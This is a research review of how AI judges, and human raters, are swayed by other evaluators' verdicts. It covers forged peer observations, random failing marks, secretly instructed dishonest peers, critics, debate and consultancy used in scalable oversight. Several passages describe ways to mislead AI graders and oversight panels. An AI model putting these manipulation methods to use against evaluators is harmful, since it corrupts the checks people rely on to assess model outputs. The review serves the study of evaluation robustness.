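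All four open judges were fairly weak at this task. Without an answer key, they rated correct answers from the question sets 3.9 on average and wrong ones 2.3. With a key, the averages were 4.9 and 1.6. They also disagreed a lot when judging blind, with an agreement score of 0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment can't show whether the better judges among them reacted less, because the four were similar in size and Guerra and colleagues did not report how well each one separated right from wrong answers.

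### Quotes from other judges

A peer can also influence a judge by reporting a fact instead of a verdict. In *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, Shu (2026) tested seven judges that can read images, each from a different company, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each judge had to pick the better of two responses to a question about an image. Before seeing the responses, the judge answered a short question about the detail on which they differed. Shu then quoted either the judge's own observation or another judge's and asked for a final verdict.

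The content of the quotes affected the judges' verdicts. Quotes from other judges were correct 18.9 percentage points more often when a judge kept its verdict than when it abandoned a correct one. The gap was 26.4 points when the quotes were the judge's own. Wrong observations by real peers overturned 23.6% of correct verdicts on the larger of two datasets.

Judges might be swayed more by their own words because they recognise them or because the prompt says whose they are. To test the effect of the label, Shu presented the judges' own observations as a peer's, without changing the text. This changed the share of right verdicts that the judges abandoned by only 0.17 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Something other than the label must therefore explain the difference between 18.9 and 26.4, such as differences in what the two kinds of quote said. Hu and Qu similarly found that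 a repeated wrong answer swayed models even when it wasn't attributed to a speaker. However, Soffer and colleagues found that labels did matter when the labels put the model and its peers in opposing groups.

Genuine quotes of peers' observations did no measurable harm overall. They raised accuracy by about one point, with a margin of error that includes zero. Judges who saw them corrected 44.6% of their initial mistakes, but judges who saw their own observations quoted corrected 36.9%, so much of the benefit may come from looking at the disputed detail again.

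Fabricated wrong observations overturned more right verdicts: 35.4% on the larger dataset and 33.2% on the smaller one. The fabricated quotes also differed from real mistakes in length and style, so these results don't show that a false quote is more persuasive because someone invented it. Shu also tested a defence that compares each quote with what the other judges observed when judging blind.

The seven judges' susceptibility to the fabricated quotes ranged from 17.1% to 47.9%. Shu's main results pool the judges' accuracy, so they don't show whether the most easily misled judges were also the least accurate when blind. Even if they were, their susceptibility could be reasonable here, because a judge that can't see an image well has good reason to rely on someone else's description of it.

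### A failing mark left in the record

The experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues covers the widest range of judges, from a 3-billion-parameter model to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Each judge scored every text 100 times per condition at each of four temperature settings, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations. Averaging over this many repetitions keeps random variation in a judge's scores from looking like the influence of other verdicts.

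The table compares scores given with no history to scores given when the prompt said the text was a revision and included a random failing mark. The standardised change is the change in score divided by how much the judge's scores normally vary.

| Judge | Change in score | Standardised change | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
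| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

Which judge was swayed most depends on how the change is measured. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest, had the largest standardised change because it gave nearly the same score to everything, so a shift of a quarter of a point counted as large. But its scores rarely crossed the pass mark, so it rejected only 3% more of the texts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 22% more. For someone using a judge to decide which drafts to accept, the strongest commercial models were by far the most affected.

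In the Llama family, too, how much a model shifted didn't clearly depend on its size. The 3-billion-parameter model shifted noticeably, but the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models hardly shifted, and the small gains and losses in their pass rates could be due to chance.

A strong judge might shift more because it understands the record better. A note that a draft failed last time is a reason to look for faults, but a model has to connect the note with the task before acting on it. Here the mark was random, so this inference misled the judges, but in a real system it could be useful.

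GPT-4.1's scores on a single creative-writing task support this explanation over simple anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that the average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt merely called the text a revision, and to 4.36 when it also included a failing mark. A failing mark of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, but if the mark had worked as an anchor, the lower one should have reduced the score more. On a summary task, however, each extra point in the earlier mark raised the new one by about 0.27 points, so GPT-4.1 may have reacted in both ways.

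The kind of text mattered too. The failing mark lowered scores by about 0.05 points on average for code reviews, but by about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. Factual answers had the largest drop of the four, even though judges in the experiment by Wang and colleagues held firm when they had something definite to check.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested whether a small open model's verdicts would sway a leading commercial model. A company had used Llama-3-8B to sort messages into three categories. Of the 441 messages that humans had also labelled, Llama got only about half right. GPT-4.1 then judged the 222 that Llama had got wrong. Without Llama's label in the prompt, GPT-4.1 chose the right category for 21.6% of them. With the wrong label included, its accuracy fell to 11.3%.

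GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong category as Llama for 65.8% of these messages before it saw any label, so most of their agreement came from mistakes GPT-4.1 made on its own. Seeing Llama's label raised the figure to 81.5%. A company that treated this agreement as confirmation would have accepted wrong labels in both conditions, and more of them when GPT-4.1 could see Llama's label.

For another 219 messages, which Llama had labelled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It adopted the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly when blind, a conformity rate of 10.2%. Although GPT-4.1 is generally the more capable model, it was right on about 49% of all 441 messages when blind, almost exactly as often as Llama. The results therefore don't show how a better judge reacts to a worse one's verdicts.

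### Why capability is hard to isolate

Some biases in AI judges weaken as accuracy rises. Yang and colleagues tested how often eight judges changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. The rate fell from 32% for Qwen3-1.7B to between 12% and 15% for MiniMax models, and its correlation with accuracy was −0.96. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when a judge picks a different answer after a swap, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, so a judge that is often right can't change often. Accuracy doesn't limit the influence of peer verdicts in this way. A judge that is right 95% of the time when it judges alone could, in principle, follow every wrong majority it sees.

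A larger experiment could still find that accurate judges follow peers less, because most of these studies had too few judges to reliably detect a weak relationship. With six judges, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with eight, about 0.71. The judges in a study also tend to be similar in capability, which makes a relationship harder to detect. Ye and colleagues, for example, chose capable models because they expected weaker ones to be too erratic.

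The opposite risk is that weaker judges look easier to sway only because they are erratic. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often judges who saw no other verdicts contradicted themselves when the order of two answers changed. Llama3-8B did so on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. Without a correction for this, Llama3-8B could look far easier to sway than Gemini.

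A stronger judge may also understand an argument better and so be easier to persuade with it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 judges with several kinds of persuasive language and found that larger models weren't significantly harder to manipulate. Llama 3.1 70B was swayed more often than the 8-billion version, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o mini.

These experiments are good evidence that we shouldn't assume a capable judge can safely see other verdicts, but much weaker evidence that capability makes no difference. None of them compared judges with widely different blind accuracy on the same items while also measuring how much their verdicts vary when they judge alone and showing them both correct and incorrect verdicts from others. Weaker judges might shift more in such a comparison, especially where they know less about the material. Still, the differences already found between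 judges of similar strength are large enough that a company choosing a judge would need to test how that particular model reacts to other verdicts.

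## What happens when judges discuss a case or hear a debate?

Discussion moves judges towards the majority view without reliably making them more accurate. Weak judges tend to give in to a lone dissenter sooner than strong judges do, but a majority sways strong judges too. When judges hear arguments instead of only verdicts, the outcome depends heavily on whether they can check those arguments, which weak judges often can't or don't do.

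Researchers often use "multi-agent debate" to describe what is really a discussion, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, two advocates argue in front of a judge.

### A judge and its critic

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether AI judges become less biased when they discuss a verdict. A judge scored two answers and gave its reasons. Another model, the critic, was encouraged by its prompt to disagree. It read the judgment, criticised it and gave its own scores. The judge could then keep or change its scores, and this continued for three rounds.

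They ran every discussion twice, once normally and once with an altered prompt, and counted how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. To alter the prompt, they swapped the two answers, lengthened one of them, asked for reasoning first, or claimed that most people preferred one answer. The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the majority claim, averaged over two sets of answer pairs.

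| Judge | Critic | No discussion | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | itself | 70.9% | 66.6% | 65.6% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | GPT-4o-mini | 70.9% | 64.0% | 64.3% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | 70.9% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 70.9% | 61.7% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | itself | 74.3% | 66.5% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% | 71.6% | 73.9% |
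| Llama 3.3 70B | itself | 77.6% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 77.6% | 76.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | itself | 71.8% | 68.3% | 68.1% |

Every pairing became less consistent after one round, by 4.4 points on average, and later rounds recovered little of the loss. Larger judges declined too. DeepSeek-V3, one of the most capable models in the experiment, kept 82% of its verdicts on one dataset when the answers swapped places, but only 72% after a round with a copy of itself. The size of the drop depended heavily on the critic. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B lost about nine points when DeepSeek-V3 was the critic and less than two when Llama was.

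Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias, but some of the effect may be noise. Two discussions of the same answers can go differently even with identical prompts, especially when the critic is looking for something to dispute. Ma and colleagues didn't report how often that happened. The other three alterations, which don't involve majorities, caused larger drops of 8 to 11 points, which is what we might expect if discussion made verdicts less repeatable in general.

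### A judge that reads the whole panel

A meta-judge reads the verdicts and reasons of several other judges and then gives a final verdict. In the version Ma and colleagues tested, the panel members judged separately, without debate. The meta-judge either picked the best judgment or wrote its own.

Meta-judges were nearly as consistent as single judges, scoring 1.4 points lower on average and 2.6 points lower under the majority claim. Most of the drop came from panels of two. After reading all four judgments and writing its own, GPT-4o-mini kept 76.5% of its verdicts under the majority claim, up from 74.3% alone, but Llama 3.3, the most consistent single judge, fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. The panel members had all seen the same majority claim, so Llama may have picked up a bias from them that it would have resisted on its own.

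Meta-judges were also bad at spotting the least biased member of a panel. Ma and colleagues added a judge modified so that the order of the two answers couldn't affect it. With this judge as a critic, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were more consistent when the answers swapped places. But the judge helped little as a panel member, because meta-judges picked its verdict less often than random choice would have. The modified judge was an older model, so the meta-judges may have preferred the other judges' better-written reasons.

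In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a similar arrangement with questions that have a right answer. One model read five peers' answers, each with a one-sentence reason, then gave the final answer. Ko and colleagues secretly instructed some of the peers to argue for the same wrong option.

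The table shows how often the deciding model was right on one set of questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. These questions describe people of different races and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The peers were copies of the deciding model, except when o4-mini, a reasoning model, was deciding. Its dishonest peers were GPT-4o.

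| Deciding model | 0 dishonest peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 94% | 90% | 79% | 64% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96% | 96% | 96% | 94% | 72% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93% | 93% | 92% | 80% | 46% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 93% | 91% | 73% | 28% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 99% | 88% | 47% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 96% | 93% | 74% | 60% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 99% | 99% | 67% | 55% | 28% |

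Qwen2.5-7B began to lose accuracy with the first dishonest peer. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o hardly changed until dishonest peers were in the majority, but then fell so steeply that both models did worse than Qwen2.5-7B when there were five dishonest peers.

The reasoning model, o4-mini, was no better at resisting dishonest peers on these questions, and its accuracy fell more than GPT-4o's when a third one was added. It did better when it could reason from the question's text. On a matching set of questions whose text does give the answer, it was still right 72% of the time against five dishonest peers, compared with 52% for GPT-4o.

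Some of this deference was reasonable. Honest copies of these models were right more than 90% of the time on the questions in the table, so a majority of them would normally be worth following. The deciding model was also prompted to combine everyone's views into one conclusion, and when all five peers were wrong, it had no correct view to include.

Stronger models faced stronger opponents in the table, so it isn't a fair test of strength. Ko and colleagues also varied the dishonest peers separately, which allows a better comparison. Across all the BBQ questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 92% of the time with honest peers, and Qwen2.5-14B about 94%. One dishonest 14-billion-parameter peer reduced these figures to 87% and 92%, while three reduced them to 70% and 69%. One dishonest peer therefore swayed the smaller model more, but a dishonest majority swayed both about equally. The comparison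 is still imperfect because the remaining honest peers were copies of the deciding model.

The larger model was much easier to sway on a yes-or-no task, in which the models had to decide whether a request called for an outside tool, such as a search engine. As the number of dishonest copies rose from one to three, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 56% to 9%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 58% to 46%.

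The larger model also responded more to how a peer argued. On BBQ questions whose text gives the answer, accuracy fell by about ten points for Qwen2.5-14B and three or four for Qwen2.5-7B when a lone dishonest peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. Appeals to expertise, logic or emotion lowered the larger model's accuracy by up to seven further points on ambiguous questions, but generally had no extra effect on the smaller one. This may be because a model that understands arguments better is easier for a skilled liar to persuade.

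### Strong and weak members of the same panel

Stronger peers are usually more persuasive than weaker ones. With three dishonest peers, Qwen2.5-7B answered 75% of BBQ questions correctly when the peers were also Qwen2.5-7B and 70% when they were Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B answered 79% correctly with Qwen2.5-7B peers and 69% with copies of itself. But on several tasks, Qwen2.5-14B misled the other Qwen models more than the more capable GPT-4o did.

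A weak member can still make a group less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three from three models of very different ability. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini was right 82.6% of the time alone, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. Each model answered, then read the others' answers and reasons and answered again, for two rounds. The table shows the change in the majority vote's accuracy, in percentage points.

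| Group | Common-sense questions | MMLU | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Replacing one Llama with Mistral made the effect of discussion on accuracy about four points worse, and replacing one GPT-4o-mini with Mistral made it one to three points worse. Most accuracy figures have standard errors of about two points, so none of these six differences is firm by itself, but all are in the same direction. About half of the loss in the Llama groups was not due to the weak member, because groups of three Llamas also became less accurate after discussion.

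The group with one of each model improved on two tests, probably because the weaker models adopted some of GPT-4o-mini's answers. But it scored only 63.4% on MMLU, far below GPT-4o-mini's score on its own.

The same willingness to give way can help a weak judge and harm a strong one. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. One is right 90% of the time and the other 50%. They disagree on half the questions, and the strong judge is right in nine out of ten of those disagreements. If each judge switches to the other's answer in one disagreement in five, regardless of who is right, the weak judge's accuracy rises from 50% to 58% and the strong judge's falls from 90% to 82%. Even a weak peer that isn't very persuasive can do harm, because a strong judge has so little to learn from it.

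Wynn and colleagues found that models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member of the group agreed with it. Ability didn't determine which models abandoned right answers. On the maths problems, the strongest and weakest models both did so far less often than Llama, which ranked between them.

### Deliberating on a verdict

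Carro and colleagues studied discussion among judges who had just heard a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about little-known science and technology, such as whether "mirror life" raises safety concerns. In the AI panels, the prompt gave each judge either a true or a false general belief about the topic, and one group outnumbered the other by one judge. The judges ruled after the debate, then discussed the case for three rounds.

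In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their verdicts 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their verdicts 53.8% of the time, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

When these judges were in the minority, they also gave up right verdicts more often (25.8% of the time) than they corrected wrong ones (17.7%). Seven-judge panels that mixed five different models showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it's hard to say whether the models or the personas made the difference. The planted beliefs also complicate the results, because a judge that keeps a false belief may just be following its prompt.

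Talking made human judges more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Some designs end the discussion as soon as everyone agrees. In each round of *SLMJury* (2026), three small judges see their own and their peers' last verdicts, then reconsider. They stop when they are unanimous or after five rounds. A judge can therefore end the discussion by giving way, even if no one has persuaded it.

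### Arguments that a judge can check

When a critic says only that a program is wrong, the judge has to rely on how often that critic is right. If the critic adds that the program crashes when the input is an empty list, the judge can work through that case to check, so the objection can be useful even if the critic is unreliable.

Suppose a critic objects to every answer it sees. Its verdict is worthless, but its objections may not be. Let $s$ be the probability that an objection survives the judge's check when the answer really is wrong, and $f$ the probability that it survives when the answer is right. An objection that survives multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by

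$$\frac{s}{f}$$

A capable judge might have $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, so a surviving objection multiplies the odds by 8. A weak judge might have $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.5$, so a surviving objection multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The weak judge gets less out of arguments because it is less able to check them. The value of a peer's verdict depends instead on the peer's accuracy, so a weak judge has more reason to rely on who is speaking.

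Elasky and colleagues' debates on programming problems and abstract visual puzzles show what happens when judges check answers themselves and when they don't. They compared a judge who heard only an answer's author defend it with one who also heard a critic. They scored each judge by averaging how well it identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones. A review of the transcripts also measured how often judges who ruled correctly had worked through the answer themselves.

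| Judge | Task | Problems it can solve alone | Change in score with a critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | code | 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | code | 59% | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | code | 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 29% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 13% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |

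The critic helped the three judges that kept checking and had no clear effect on the two that checked less. The gain for Qwen3.5-35B shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but was still significant.

Elasky and colleagues argue that a judge's raw ability doesn't explain the split. The puzzle results support this, because Gemini 3 Flash benefited even though it could solve few of the puzzles. On the code problems, however, only the strongest of the three judges benefited, and three pairs of models are too few to show whether ability explains the split.

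For gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so even careful checking might have helped them little. For the same reason, their reduced checking did no visible harm. If the critic had been worse than the judge, or dishonest, a judge that had stopped checking would have been much more easily misled.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges that had benefited gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

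### Weak and strong judges of a debate

Early experiments on AI debate gave the judge less information than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had judges answer reading-comprehension questions about a passage that only the debaters could see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer. The debaters could tell the judge what was in the passage, so the judge gained facts as well as arguments.

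Kenton and colleagues' *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to maths, coding, logic and images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the results, debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. In 2025, Engels and colleagues noted that earlier work had tried only a few models and had not explicitly compared different judges.

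The effect of debate varied by judge in Carro and colleagues' study. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy changed by three percentage points or less for three other commercial models.

All three small open models became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what guessing between two options would achieve. The two skilled advocates apparently cancelled out the benefit of Gemma's prior knowledge, as one would expect of a judge equally swayed by both sides.

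Human judges are an exception to the idea that weak judges gain least. They rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, although they probably knew less about the topics than any of the models. They had more room to improve because they started below 50%. The AI judges had probably seen the facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information.

Weak judges may do better when the experts cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two expert models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% for the weakest judge and worsened them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. The suggested explanation is that a weak judge finds it easier to verify an agreed answer than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. But a weak judge may also be more likely to accept an agreed answer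 without checking it, which would make the judge look accurate whenever the experts are right. A second pair of experts showed no significant differences between judges, so the result comes from only one pair.

### One adviser who may be wrong

In debate research, consultancy is the setup most like seeing one other evaluator's verdict, because the judge hears from a single expert. In the standard version, the researcher assigns the expert the right answer to argue for half the time and the wrong answer the other half. A judge that always agreed with the expert would therefore score 50%, and a judge that ignored the expert would be as accurate as it is without one.

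*Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of bias in human oversight, describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger, more persuasive consultants. Because the consultants were often wrong, the judges became less accurate.

Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as their AI judge for consultancy. Without a planted belief, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. It changed a right answer to a wrong one in 11.5% of sessions and a wrong answer to a right one in 3.7%.

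These figures combine sessions with right and wrong advisers, but they allow a rough estimate of the effect of each. Suppose that the judge only changed its answers to agree with the adviser, and that its initial mistakes were spread evenly between the two kinds of session. Then wrong advisers overturned about 27% of its right answers, and right advisers corrected about 47% of its wrong ones, though the second figure rests on only seven corrections. On these assumptions, the judge was somewhat more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, but it had far more right answers to begin with.

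Giving the judge a belief beforehand made it less selective about which advice it followed. By the same reasoning, wrong advisers overturned about 45% of its right answers when the belief was true, and right advisers corrected about 40% of its wrong answers when the belief was false. Debate instead pushed this judge slightly further towards whatever belief it had started with. Consultancy didn't help human judges either, and their score fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

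Elasky and colleagues used a milder form, in which the adviser argues for an answer it produced itself. Hearing the adviser made judges more likely to approve its answer, whether or not it was right. In the three pairings where adding a critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The two weakest judges on the code problems were also the least likely to check a lone adviser's work.

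None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the judge's strength when an adviser is wrong. Carro and colleagues tested consultancy with only one AI judge, the 2024 experiment varied the adviser's strength, and Elasky and colleagues changed the judge and the adviser together.

### Judge strength and visible verdicts together

No published debate experiment appears to have varied both the judge's strength and whether it could see other judges' verdicts, while tracking how each judge's verdict changed. Ko and colleagues varied a model's strength and the number of dishonest peers, but their models answered questions rather than judging arguments.

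*Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested panels of differing strength, whose jurors looked for faulty steps in other models' reasoning, first separately and then in a moderated discussion. In panels of weaker open models, discussion led to fewer false alarms than keeping every step that any juror had flagged, but it missed slightly more real faults. A blind majority vote missed many more, catching only 38% to 63% of real faults across the panels. These results describe the panel's final verdict, so they don't show whether weak jurors dropped their false alarms because they saw the mistake or because others disagreed.

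The missing experiment would take fairly little work, because researchers could reuse saved debate transcripts and add either the other judges' verdicts or, as a control, neutral text.

Weak judges would probably be swayed more when the arguments are hard to follow, since another judge's verdict may then be the clearest information they have. But judges who heard the same speeches may have fallen for the same misleading argument, so their agreement would be weak evidence. Seeing a verdict might also discourage a judge from checking, as the critic apparently discouraged gpt-oss-20B. Strong judges would probably cope better with one mistaken colleague, but they might not resist a mistaken majority, since GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B collapsed once most of their peers were wrong.

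## Do less accurate crowd workers follow visible labels more?

Less accurate crowd workers probably do follow visible labels more, but not as much as they should. Labelling experiments show that visible votes change crowd workers' choices, but don't compare accurate workers with inaccurate ones. The evidence on skill comes from studies where people estimated quantities or took advice. People who knew less, or whose first answers were further off, tended to move more towards others' answers, yet they often still gave their own views too much weight.

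### Earlier workers' labels

*Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) tested how visible votes affect relevance judgments, a routine task in search engineering. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a topic and a document, then decided whether the document was relevant to the topic. Expert assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, had already judged the same pairs. Workers who saw no votes matched the experts' judgments about 80% of the time.

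Eickhoff then showed workers how many others had supposedly chosen each option. The first experiment used invented counts, which ranged from zero to ten out of ten earlier workers choosing "relevant". The higher the count, the more often workers chose "relevant", whether or not it was correct. Counts between four and six had little effect.

In the second experiment the counts were true, and accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. Eickhoff attributes the loss to early mistakes that later workers copied. In a larger run, with 4,500 pairs and three workers per pair, accuracy was 79% for blind workers and 69% for exposed ones.

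Copying alone doesn't easily explain a loss of ten points. A worker who copies a randomly chosen earlier worker will be right as often as that worker, so average accuracy should stay near 79%. Following a majority can lower accuracy when most mistakes fall on a few misleading documents, but with three workers per pair, later workers probably saw only one or two earlier votes. Some workers may have read less carefully once they could see votes, as two of the AI judges Elasky and colleagues tested checked less after hearing a critic.

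The nine sets of topics in the larger run differed in difficulty, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how visible votes affect workers who are struggling. On the two hardest sets, both medical, workers who saw no votes were right 71% and 68% of the time, and showing votes lowered accuracy by only one point on each set. On the other seven, accuracy without votes was between 79% and 85%, and showing them lowered it by 3 to 22 points. Workers may still have followed the votes often on the medical topics, since replacing one doubtful answer with another would barely have changed their accuracy.

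Eickhoff also trained two kinds of search-ranking model on each of three document collections. In five of the six cases, the model trained on exposed workers' labels ranked documents significantly worse than the one trained on blind workers' labels.

Workers can hold on to their own earlier labels too. Eickhoff asked some workers to judge a document from its age, its length and a meaningless number called the "k-Index", then showed them the text and let them change their answer. Their first labels were right 49% of the time, as expected from guessing. After they read the text, this rose to 67%, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. People who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway than people who see others' votes first. Most of the experiments below asked for an answer before showing others' labels, so they may understate how much visible labels sway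 people who haven't yet answered.

Popularity can also strengthen other biases. In *Quantifying the impact of cognitive biases in question-answering systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018), people chose the best answer from a list. They favoured answers near the top, especially when those answers seemed popular.

### Estimating with others' answers in view

Numerical estimates show how far a person moves, not only whether they switch. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. They worked in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. The students sat in separate cubicles and earned money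 only for accuracy, so they had little reason to conform just to fit in.

Seeing others' estimates made the students' answers much more alike but didn't significantly improve their collective estimate. The students still became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that influence undermines the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of people's combined guesses to be more accurate than most individual guesses.

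The students themselves did become more accurate on average, as a simple identity shows. If each person's error is the squared distance between their estimate and the truth, then

$$\text{average individual error} = \text{error of the group's mean} + \text{variance of the estimates}$$

When estimates converge and the group's mean stays the same, the variance falls, so the average individual error must fall too. Lorenz and colleagues measured errors on a logarithmic scale because a few guesses were enormous, but the same relationship holds on that scale.

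Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, applied this identity to six earlier experiments, including the one in Zurich. Estimates converged in 90% of the 2,236 trials, in each of which one group answered one question. People who revised their estimates were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, even when their group's mean became less accurate. But in groups where one central person's estimate reached everyone, individuals were about as likely to get worse as to improve when the mean became less accurate.

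Visible labels may therefore help individual workers without improving their combined answer. A company that averages twelve ratings already benefits from differences between the raters. If the raters see each other's scores first, they may become more confident without making the average more accurate.

### Do accurate people revise less?

A group's mean estimate can improve if its less accurate members move further towards the mean than its more accurate ones. Suppose three people guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 100. Ann says 105, Ben says 130 and Cat says 155, so the mean is 130. Everyone sees the mean and may move towards it. Ben's guess already equals the mean, so only Ann and Cat can change it by moving.

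| How far they move towards the mean | Final estimates | New mean | Error of the mean | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 105, 130, 155 | 130 | 30 | 1,317 |
| Ann and Cat both move 50% | 117.5, 130, 142.5 | 130 | 30 | 1,004 |
| Ann moves 20%, Cat 80% | 110, 130, 135 | 125 | 25 | 742 |
| Ann moves 80%, Cat 20% | 125, 130, 150 | 135 | 35 | 1,342 |

This works even if nobody knows who is right, as long as Ann changes her guess less than Cat does, because Ann then has more influence over the final mean. If Cat changes less, the group does worse than if nobody had seen the others' guesses.

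Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that real groups resemble the third row of the table. They placed 1,040 people in networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. After giving a first estimate, each person twice saw the average answer of the people linked to them and could revise their own. In half the networks, everyone had four links. In the others, one central person was linked to everyone else, and the rest were linked only to that person.

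In the networks where everyone had four links, the spread of the estimates fell by 43%. The error of the mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13 trials. People whose first estimates were less accurate revised them more (correlation 0.41), partly because a person with a bad estimate is usually further from their neighbours' estimates and has more room to move. After allowing for that distance, the correlation was 0.25, so less accurate people did move more, but the tendency was weak. The mean improved most on the questions where this tendency was strongest.

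In the centralised networks, the group's mean improved when the central person's first estimate was on the same side of it as the truth, and worsened when it wasn't. A labelling platform that shows everyone the first worker's answer creates much the same network. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that both the pattern of influence and the starting estimates matter.

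Becker and colleagues measured people's accuracy on a particular estimate. Their result therefore shows that people yield more on questions where their first answer is inaccurate, but it is weaker evidence about whether generally unskilled people yield more.

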